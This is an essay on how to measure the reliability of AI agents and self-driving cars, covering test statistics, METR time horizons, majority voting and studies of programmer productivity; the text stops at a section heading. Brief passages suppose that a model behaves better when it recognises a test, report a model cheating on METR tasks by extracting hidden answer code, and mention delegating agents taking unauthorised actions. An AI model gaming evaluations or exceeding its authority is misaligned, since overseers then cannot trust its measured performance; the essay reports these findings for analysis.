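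How much testing a claim of reliability needs remains an open question. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes how IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, discusses what regulators should do when expensive analyses that support claims that accidents are very unlikely so often turn out to be wrong.

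There is less of this additional evidence for learned systems, because it is hard to prove things about them and a newly trained model may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody chose.

### Three conditions that learned systems break

Most useful agents don't need to be as reliable as flight controls, and testing 160 refunds is easy. But the rule of three holds only if the test cases resemble real use, the trials are independent and the system stays the same. Learned systems can easily violate all three conditions.

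Test cases stop resembling real use when the inputs change. Suppose an office tests its refund agent in June, when most customers are returning something they bought for themselves. In January many are returning gifts, so the person asking for the refund isn't the person who paid. Even if the agent made no mistakes in June, the office knows little about how it will handle these requests. Pan and colleagues list new users, sensors, policies and document collections among the causes of such drift. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for converting a program's measured reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

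A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If every test customer has an invented name and an order number ending in 000, a model could in principle follow the rules more carefully for those customers than for real ones. The clean run would then put an upper bound on its failure rate only for requests that look like tests. Running ten times as many of these tests would not fix that. The office would need test cases that the model can't distinguish from real ones, or checks on a sample of its real work.

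Trials are not independent when failures cluster. Suppose the office tries 30 requests ten times each and sees no failures. If the agent always treats the same request the same way, the office has run only 30 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, not 1%.

Pan and colleagues found clustering in records of self-driving cars that companies tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies had to report each *disengagement*, when a car left autonomous mode. If disengagements were independent, the variance of the monthly counts would roughly equal their average, after allowing for mileage and any steady trend. The variance was about twice that level for Waymo and three times that level for Pony AI. When the variance is three times what independence would produce, 300 trials provide roughly as much information as 100 independent ones.

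Waymo's disengagement rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but once the researchers allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. They don't know what caused the variation, but changes in the cars or their routes may have contributed.

The remaining condition fails whenever somebody updates the system. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a month and its supplier replaces the model every month. Even if the agent never fails, the office can't use the rule of three to show a failure rate below 0.3% for any one version. To show a rate below one in 100,000, it would need to run the same version for 25 years without a failure. The same problem applies to an update that fixes a known mistake. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to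 become confident that it hasn't.

### What a reliability claim must include

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it names a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. "Our refund agent is 99% reliable" names none of them. The office could instead make a claim like this:

- **Failure definition:** the agent pays the wrong amount or skips the identity check.
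- **Operating envelope:** customers write in English about orders under £200, and the agent uses the current order database and refund policy.
- **Evidence:** staff checked 300 requests, chosen at random from last month's, and found no failures.

A manager could now dispute the claim by saying that revealing one customer's address to another should count as a failure, even if the refund is correct. Pan and colleagues also want the definition of failure to include unacceptable ways of reaching a correct result, such as privacy breaches and unauthorised actions. If the staff did not check for such breaches, the 300 requests provide no evidence about them.

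The evidence applies to the whole system that the office tested. Pan and colleagues say the office should record any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it searches, and retest any part the change may affect. They also want evidence from monitoring after release, because the inputs can change even if the system stays the same.

Evidence from earlier tests keeps some of its value after someone corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions, and a company that repeated every test after every change might put off useful repairs. The difficulty is deciding how much of the old evidence still applies. In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace which parts use the changed line. Retraining a neural network can alter its answers on subjects absent from the new training data, so it's much harder to tell which tests the office can safely skip.

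Pan and colleagues also recommend testing under deliberately difficult conditions, such as corrupted memory or malicious web pages, because random testing may rarely encounter them. Such tests reveal failures sooner but don't show how often they will occur in use. If an agent fails on a tenth of malicious pages, its owner still needs to know what fraction of the pages it visits are malicious.

### Why incident reports do not give a failure rate

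Newspapers and public databases collect many examples of AI failures. Pan and colleagues mention a report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and an invented quotation from a court. The case shows that such failures can happen and suggests what to check for. But it can't show how often they happen, because nobody knows how many reports consultants wrote with the same tools, or how many of the others contained unnoticed errors.

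A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. A count of failures alone can rank systems in the wrong order. In the California records, Waymo had 224 disengagements and its competitor Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars had driven much further. Waymo's rate was 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, about a seventh of Zoox's 0.593.

Even the corrected comparison doesn't show whose cars were safer. A disengagement is not a crash, and a cautious safety driver may take control where a careless one would not. Pan and colleagues note that the measure misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. Counting crashes per mile avoids this problem, and companies now operate enough driverless cars to do this.

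### How safe are driverless cars?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars were no worse would take

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

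Real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes, which raises the number of test miles needed. Kalra and Paddock found that driverless cars that were really 20% safer than human drivers would need to travel about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations and other kinds of test, pilot schemes, and regulations that could change as evidence accumulated.

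Crashes are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that driverless cars from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The comparison counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

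AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports 64 Waymo crashes over 50 million miles. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. That whole range is far below the human rate, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall difference.

Luck could easily explain some of the differences between cities. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where IIHS had only a small sample. TechSpot adds that Waymo was still testing in Austin and had not fully opened its service there.

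In more recent figures, Waymo reports that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports the following rates per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
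| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo benefits from such figures, but there are some reasons to take them seriously. It must report these crashes to the federal government, and it lets other researchers download the list of cases. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes over a shorter period, close to Waymo's result. But IIHS president David Harkey said the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough.

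The human benchmark requires more judgment. It comes from police records, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the injury comparison, Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the difference would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

The figure for serious injuries and deaths is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. The true difference could be somewhat smaller than 95%, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of it. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so later reports could raise the count.

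None of this establishes a fatality rate. Even if no one had died in a crash involving these cars, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. That rate is only a rough comparison because it includes motorways and country roads.

A large improvement would be easier to demonstrate than a small one. If Waymo's true fatality rate were 80% below that human rate, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that its cars were safer. Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they could reach that total in about a year and a half. Waymo gathered much of this evidence while its cars were already carrying passengers, which fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers could not gather it all before release.

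The results also apply to particular driving conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo's benchmark leaves out motorways. The figures are not evidence about other companies' cars, which have different software and sensors. They also combine miles from several years, during which Waymo expanded into new areas. If it also changed its software, a recent version could be better or worse than the average.

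## Do small error rates ruin long tasks?

An error rate that is acceptable for a single action can make a hundred-step task likely to fail. If an agent must get every step right and does so 95% of the time at each step, it completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. At 99% per step, it completes a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. The calculation is the same as for pass^k, with steps in place of attempts.

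Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used this argument in talks in 2023 to claim that language models needed a fundamental redesign. He assumed that each word fragment a model writes has some probability *e* of making the answer wrong. An answer of *n* fragments is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
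|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The same arithmetic also means that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, although a test of single steps would hardly show the improvement.

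### What the calculation assumes

Multiplying the probabilities this way assumes that errors are independent, all steps are equally hard, and the agent can't recover from a mistake.

Errors that cluster in a few tasks do less damage than independent ones. An agent that does a hundred tasks of a hundred steps each might misread its instructions in one task, get every step of it wrong, and make no mistakes in the other 99. It would get 99% of its steps right and complete 99% of its tasks. With the same accuracy per step but independent errors, it would complete only about 37%.

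For the same average success rate per step, an agent is less likely to finish a task if some steps are harder for it than others. An agent that can do everything in a hundred-step task except log in gets 99% of the steps right but never finishes. Its owner may not mind much, because a person can log in for it.

In practice, the ability to correct errors matters most. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step detects and corrects nine out of ten errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and its success rate on hundred-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%. LeCun's version of the argument omits this because it assumes that an answer can't be recovered after an error. But after writing an incorrect sum, a model can point out the error and redo the calculation.

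Agents do seem to have become better at this. Researchers at METR, a Berkeley organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, read the records of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They saw that agents had become markedly better since GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had already failed. Researchers therefore have to measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, because they can't work it out from the algebra alone.

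### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. METR estimates these horizons by having agents attempt software tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to the results. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

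According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's figure for those.

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

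2^(−*t*/*T*).

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In this model, a task is a chain of smaller tasks that must all succeed. The chance of success is the same whether we divide an hour's work into six pieces or sixty.

The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives

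*t* = *T* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32*T*,

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model that METR had then tested, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes. The model predicts 19 minutes instead of 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the misses were all in the same direction.

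Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was much further from the prediction. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was about 93 minutes, but the measured one was 27 minutes.

Some of the gap may be noise. Commenters in the forum thread *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noticed that the 80% horizon had hardly moved since the previous leading model, while the 50% horizon, which had very wide error bars, had jumped. If the true 50% horizon were 84 minutes, Ord's model would fit perfectly.

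People's results don't fit the model well either. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them 25% at three hours, about 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve. They still succeeded more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. Ord gives the twelve-hour prediction as 6.25%, but his own rule gives that figure for six hours. He suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures might mix people of different ability.

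### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose failure rate changes with age. The chance of success is

e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

where *s* sets the time scale and *k* the direction of change. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. The fitted value was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

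A falling error rate makes the 80% horizon shorter relative to the 50% horizon. With *k* = 0.6, the predicted ratio is 0.32^(1/0.6), or about 0.15, which gives Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. This is closer to the measured 27 minutes than the 93 minutes predicted by a constant rate. A *k* just below 0.5 would match the measurement exactly, but Opus 4.5's fitted *k* was similar to that of other models, and Ord said this puzzled him.

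The choice of curve matters far more for someone who needs high reliability. For a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies that the agent succeeds 99% of the time on tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. With *k* = 0.6, it succeeds that often only on tasks that take a person about 15 seconds. Ord also found that the Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20.

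METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains why it gives no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same pace as the others, but its current length can't be worked out from that pace.

Tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty, which is a serious problem for inferring a falling failure rate from such curves. Ord mentioned this in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The failure rate within each task is constant. The 50% horizon over the whole set is about 97 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes. A single constant rate with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 31 minutes. The rate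 seems to fall only because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy group.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a METR-style curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, so we can't tell from its curve which is true.

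Zhao's remedy is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, doing a one-hour task twice is as risky as doing an equally demanding two-hour task once. The share of one-hour tasks on which two runs both succeed should then equal the share of two-hour tasks that a single run completes. If the first share is larger, lengthening a task lowers the chance of success more than repeating it does, which suggests that the failure rate rises during the task.

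In METR's public data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. The evidence pointed to a rising rate for five leading models on the original tasks, including Claude Opus 4.5. That result held when Zhao compared only runs started at different times, which are less likely to share a technical fault. The result was less consistent on METR's newer set of tasks, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on.

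Even a rising rate could have two explanations. Early mistakes may make later failure more likely, or a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs to do it. Zhao says that telling these apart requires experiments that stop the same task at several lengths. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.

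### Most failures depend on the task

Repeated runs also show how much of an agent's failure is due to chance. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had been equally likely to make a mistake in every minute of every task, its chance of success on these tasks would have been between about 40% and 63%, and all six runs would have had the same result on at most 7% of the tasks. In fact, they had the same result on about two-thirds. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in 26 models. All runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by a calculation that treated the runs as independent given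 the task's length.

Random errors that accumulate step by step therefore explain only part of the failure on long tasks. Much of it comes from tasks that a given model nearly always fails, perhaps because they contain one step it can't do. This leaves users better off than the compounding argument suggests, because a few trials will often show whether an agent can do a recurring job.

Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for the models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant failure rate per minute can't explain this, since it would make models much more likely to fail a 30-minute task than a 2-minute one.

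### What happened to the horizon after 2025?

Time horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on its larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). In May, it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, 2026). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

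METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success gives a longer horizon than counting it as a failure, as an employer surely would.

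In November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

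A long horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that an agent can do any job of that length. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and describes its tasks as cleaner than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents do in practice. He cites OpenAI's figures, in which the 80% horizon for real internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. METR's and OpenAI's figures measure different work, so both can be right.

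### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

A model can fail at a long task because it doesn't know what to do or because it makes mistakes carrying out steps it knows. Sinha and colleagues tested the second cause alone by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The models still failed when the simple tasks were made longer, which the researchers attribute to errors in execution rather than reasoning.

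They also found that errors were not independent, because a model was more likely to make a mistake when its input contained its own earlier mistakes. They call this *self-conditioning* and found that the length of the text alone did not explain it. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so text full of errors may make another error a more plausible continuation.

Self-conditioning makes no difference if the first error ruins the task, but if errors can be repaired, it leaves more of them to repair. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterwards. Over a hundred steps it will make about 2.5 errors on average, compared with 1 if its error rate had stayed at 1%.

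Larger models were no less prone to the effect. Letting models think before answering reduced it and enabled them to carry out much longer tasks in one go. Another possible remedy is to give the next step to a fresh copy of the model that sees only the current state of the work and none of the past errors. This works only if someone can describe that state completely and correctly.

### How unreliable parts can make a reliable whole

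Engineers faced the problem of compounding errors long before language models. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could do a long calculation if each of its parts sometimes failed at random. He proposed doing every step several times and taking a majority vote before going on.

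Three voters who are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, produce a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

If three voters are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, majority voting reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Voting helps only if the voters are right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

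In von Neumann's machines, the part that counted the votes could fail too. If each input is wrong with probability *h* and the vote-counter reverses its result with probability *v*, the output is wrong with probability

*v* + (1 − 2*v*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³).

With *h* = 10% and *v* = 1%, the result of the vote is wrong about 3.7% of the time. If three such results, produced independently, go into another vote, the error rate falls again. After several rounds it settles at about 1% and stays there however long the calculation continues, whereas without voting the errors would keep accumulating. The scheme works only if the vote-counter fails less than one time in six, because above that rate repeated voting makes the output no better than a coin toss.

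Redundancy requires extra equipment. In the simplest version, each additional round triples the number of parts, so von Neumann designed another version that carried every signal on a bundle of wires. Redundancy is much easier to arrange with language models, because a company can get another vote by sending the same request again.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applied this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

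For a 90% chance of making that many moves without a mistake, a model would need an error rate of about one in ten million per move. The researchers had no model that accurate, so they split the puzzle into single moves and gave each one to fresh copies of a language model. Each copy saw the current position and the strategy but not the history. The copies voted until one answer was ahead by a set number of votes. The system also threw out replies with signs of confusion, such as a wrong format. It completed the whole puzzle without an error.

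A calculation shows why a small lead is enough. If each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the first answer to lead by *m* votes wins, the right answer wins with a probability of at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*m*).

With *p* = 99% and a lead of three, about one move in a million goes wrong, so the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is roughly one in three. With a lead of four, which takes about four votes per move on average, the error rate falls to about one in a hundred million and the chance of finishing rises to 99%. Each extra vote of lead cuts the error rate about a hundredfold, so high reliability takes few extra votes once the individual votes are accurate enough.

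The Towers of Hanoi suited the method unusually well. The researchers knew in advance how to divide the puzzle, and could give the model a strategy that always works. A short list of discs describes the position completely, so a fresh copy doesn't need a record of earlier moves. Each position has exactly one right move, which makes votes easy to count. The moves are also about equally easy, so there was unlikely to be one that most of the copies would get wrong.

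Few long jobs have all these features. Two programmers may fix the same bug with different code, so a vote that compared their text would show no agreement. Testing both fixes might settle the matter, but that would replace voting with checking. METR doesn't count a job as long if it splits easily into separate pieces. It treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In its view, a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems.

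Splitting work among agents can also create new failures. Pan and colleagues mention experiments in which agents delegated work down a hierarchy. In some arrangements, adding levels led the agents to complete more of the work but also to take more unauthorised actions, which a measure of completed tasks alone would have missed.

### When copies fail together

Voting, like the averaging of o4-mini's answers, reduces scattered errors but not the mistakes that every copy makes.

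Suppose again that each of three copies is right 90% of the time, but that all three get the same 8% of questions wrong and their remaining errors are independent. The majority is then right about 91.9% of the time instead of 97.2%. Adding more copies can't raise that above 92%, because every copy gets the other 8% wrong.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that failures of this kind are common. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the agents' separate failure rates to estimate the chance of a joint failure. The agreement between repeated runs in METR's data implies the same. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every run and completed another third on every run. A vote among its runs would have added cost without changing the result on any of these tasks. On the remaining tasks, where results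 were mixed, voting could have helped only if most of the runs succeeded.

These figures come from whole tasks, many of them hours long, and single steps may behave differently. The Towers of Hanoi result shows that for some steps, the errors vary enough between runs for voting to remove nearly all of them. The owner of a particular job can test whether this is true of it by running the same step many times and checking whether the same errors repeat.

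Using different models should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Nguyen and Fithian gave each task a single difficulty score for all 26 models, and their method predicted results on new tasks better than METR's did. This suggests models from different companies tend to have trouble with the same tasks. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1% of tasks. If both fail on 8%, the second model will succeed on just a fifth of the tasks the first one fails, and that helps only when somebody can tell which model is right.

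## Can checking make an unreliable system useful?

When two models disagree, the second helps only if someone can tell which is right. Being able to check answers also makes a single model more useful, because a user can tolerate many failures if they are easy to find.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking the results adds two quantities to the break-even formula for an unchecked system. Let *k* be the cost of a check and *d* the share of failures it catches. Suppose the user does the job by hand whenever a check catches a failure. As before, *p* is the success rate, *c* the running cost, *L* the loss from an unnoticed failure and *A* the value of the best alternative, which here is doing the job by hand from the start. Let *h* be the labour that a success saves.

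Compared with working by hand, a success gains *h*. A failure that the user catches gains nothing, because the user does the job by hand after all. A failure that slips through costs *A* + *L*, since the user suffers the damage and also lacks the good result that working by hand would have produced. This happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The user pays *k* and *c* every time, so the average gain per use is

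*p*·*h* − *k* − *c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)(*A* + *L*).

If the check catches every failure, the last term is zero and using the system pays when

*p* > (*k* + *c*) / *h*.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, a system's attempt at it takes 10 minutes to check, and the system costs almost nothing to run. The system saves time if it succeeds in more than one of every six attempts. At a 20% success rate, checking five attempts takes 50 minutes and the one success saves 60, so the user gains 10 minutes even though the system fails four times out of five.

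A user could also let the system try again after a failure. If attempts are independent, getting one good result takes 1/*p* attempts on average, for an average total time of (*k* + *c*)/*p*. This is less than *h* under the same condition as before, so retrying requires the same minimum success rate but saves more time above it. At a 50% success rate, the user saves an average of 20 minutes per task by redoing failures by hand and 40 by retrying. In practice, many failures would recur, as METR's repeated runs showed.

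The effort needed to check a result varies widely between jobs. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, even if it took an hour to solve. Checking that a summary of a 300-page report leaves out nothing important requires reading the report, which is most of the work of writing the summary. If *k* is as large as *h*, even a perfect system is useless when every result is checked. The critic is right that, for such jobs, finding failures takes as much effort as doing the work.

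The formula also shows when to stop checking. A check prevents an average loss of (1 − *p*)·*d*·(*A* + *L*) per use, so it is worthwhile only if that loss exceeds *k*. As failures become rarer, the loss prevented by the same check eventually falls below *k*.

### What happens when attention slips

The share of failures a person catches can change with the system's reliability. Someone who finds a mistake in every fifth result has a reason to keep looking, while someone who has read forty good results in a row may start to skim.

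The next table uses invented numbers to show how this could make a better system less useful. As before, a success saves 60 minutes, a check takes 10 and running the system takes no time. A missed failure loses 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours of work.

| Success rate | Share of failures the user catches | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 60% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 50% | 39 minutes |

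Improving the system from 80% to 95% reduces the gain by more than half. The system now fails a quarter as often, but the user misses eight times as large a share of the failures, so two tasks in a hundred end in an unnoticed failure instead of one. To do as well as before, the user would have to catch at least 71% of failures. At 99%, failures are so rare that the user's inattention matters much less. Checking now saves an average of 10 minutes per task but also takes 10 minutes, so this user would do just as well without it.

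The essay *The valley of medium reliability* describes a similar dip in safety. People whose electricity often fails keep candles and torches ready, and hospitals have backup power. The danger is greatest where power fails so rarely that nobody prepares for it, but a failure would be serious. The essay also says that satellite navigation became dangerous when it improved enough for people to trust it blindly, then became less dangerous as it improved further. These are anecdotes, and the essay doesn't measure people's trust or the accidents it caused.

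Experiments with alarms and other aids support part of the idea. In Schuler's synthesis, for example, people checked a better aid's advice less often. Some reduction is justified, because a more reliable aid needs less checking. Benefit falls only if people reduce their checking faster than the aid improves. There is evidence that people's dependence on an aid grows by less than its improvement justifies, which suggests that they often don't reduce their checking that fast.

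Language models may be harder to supervise than alarms because their failures can look just like their successes. An invented reference has an author, a title and a date, like a real one. Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that contained invented references, so any checks the consultants made missed them. It isn't clear whether they trusted the software, were short of time or didn't check the references at all.

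### Does AI help programmers after they check its work?

Programming is a good place to look for a net benefit, because programmers use AI heavily and have to read, test and repair what it writes. METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to speed them up.

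On those figures, a task that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. Prompting, waiting, checking and repairing therefore took 11 minutes more than the AI saved. This is now a historical result, from a trial of early-2025 tools used by people who knew their projects very well.

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial of newer tools with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The estimate for the new developers was 4% less time (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

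METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed much of the work people expected AI to help with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse. Some developers also found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

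METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The refusals show that developers found AI valuable, but developers had also expected a benefit in the 2025 trial, when AI slowed them down.

The earlier trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes leaving out of the study tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended jobs, where AI might have saved more time, because these were hard to describe neatly enough.

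Records from a whole company avoid the problem of refusals, though they can't replace random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they take effect. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

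The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of it. The company's spending on its main AI tool reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, while allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of which could have been due to chance. The company also offered unusually good conditions, with no limit on how much AI its developers could use.

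The gain was concentrated in newer code. When developers started using AI, their output rose by an estimated 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the researchers could not rule out that AI had no effect. They note that this fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers down on mature open-source projects.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

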